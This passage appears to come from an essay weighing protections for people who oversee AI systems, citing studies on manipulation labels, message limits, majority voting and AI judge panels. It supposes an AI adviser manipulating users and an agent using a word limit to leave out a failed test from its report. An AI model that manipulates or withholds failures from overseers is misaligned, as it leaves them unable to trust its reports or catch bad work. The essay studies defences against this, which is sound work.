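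The study also lacked a group that saw the labels while talking to an honest adviser, so we can't tell whether the interface helped people recognise manipulation or just made them wary of everything the chatbot said. Wariness may be reasonable for someone choosing investments, but an overseer who distrusts every report will soon reject good work along with bad. The researchers tested all the parts of the interface together in a single session, so we also don't know which part produced the effect or whether people would stop noticing the labels over time.

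Limits on message volume have some experimental support, though neither of the studies below tested people overseeing an agent at work. When an AI was held to roughly a human debater's length and speed, it no longer outperformed coached human debaters, and word limits kept Kenton's critic from overwhelming the judge. With a working agent, a limit could backfire, because an agent given 150 words to report a day's work could use the limit as an excuse to leave out a failed test. Limiting the agent's arguments for its own work would be safer than limiting the records it must hand over.

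There is better evidence for independent second opinions. Carro and colleagues combined participants' verdicts into group decisions. After a debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups that discussed the question for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward.

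Voting improves accuracy only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 61% of the time. If each is right only 41% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time. A system that misleads all the judges in the same direction therefore lowers a panel's accuracy more than a single judge's. This matters most for a company whose reviewers all use the same assistant, and the obvious precaution is to ask someone who hasn't used it.

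In experiments with panels of AI judges that were all copies of one model, judges who held the right answer but were in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and forcing a panel to agree made it less accurate. Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three. Discussion did improve panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

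Time to deliberate without the system seems to be the least tested protection, though there is good reason to think it would help. In Hackenburg's study, the AI's effect on political opinions had mostly faded after several months. An overseer can't wait months to approve a database change, and nobody measured how much of the effect had gone by the next morning. An employer could test whether a short delay helps by holding a random half of the non-urgent requests overnight, having the overseer decide from the records without the agent's summary, and counting how many planted errors she catches in each half.
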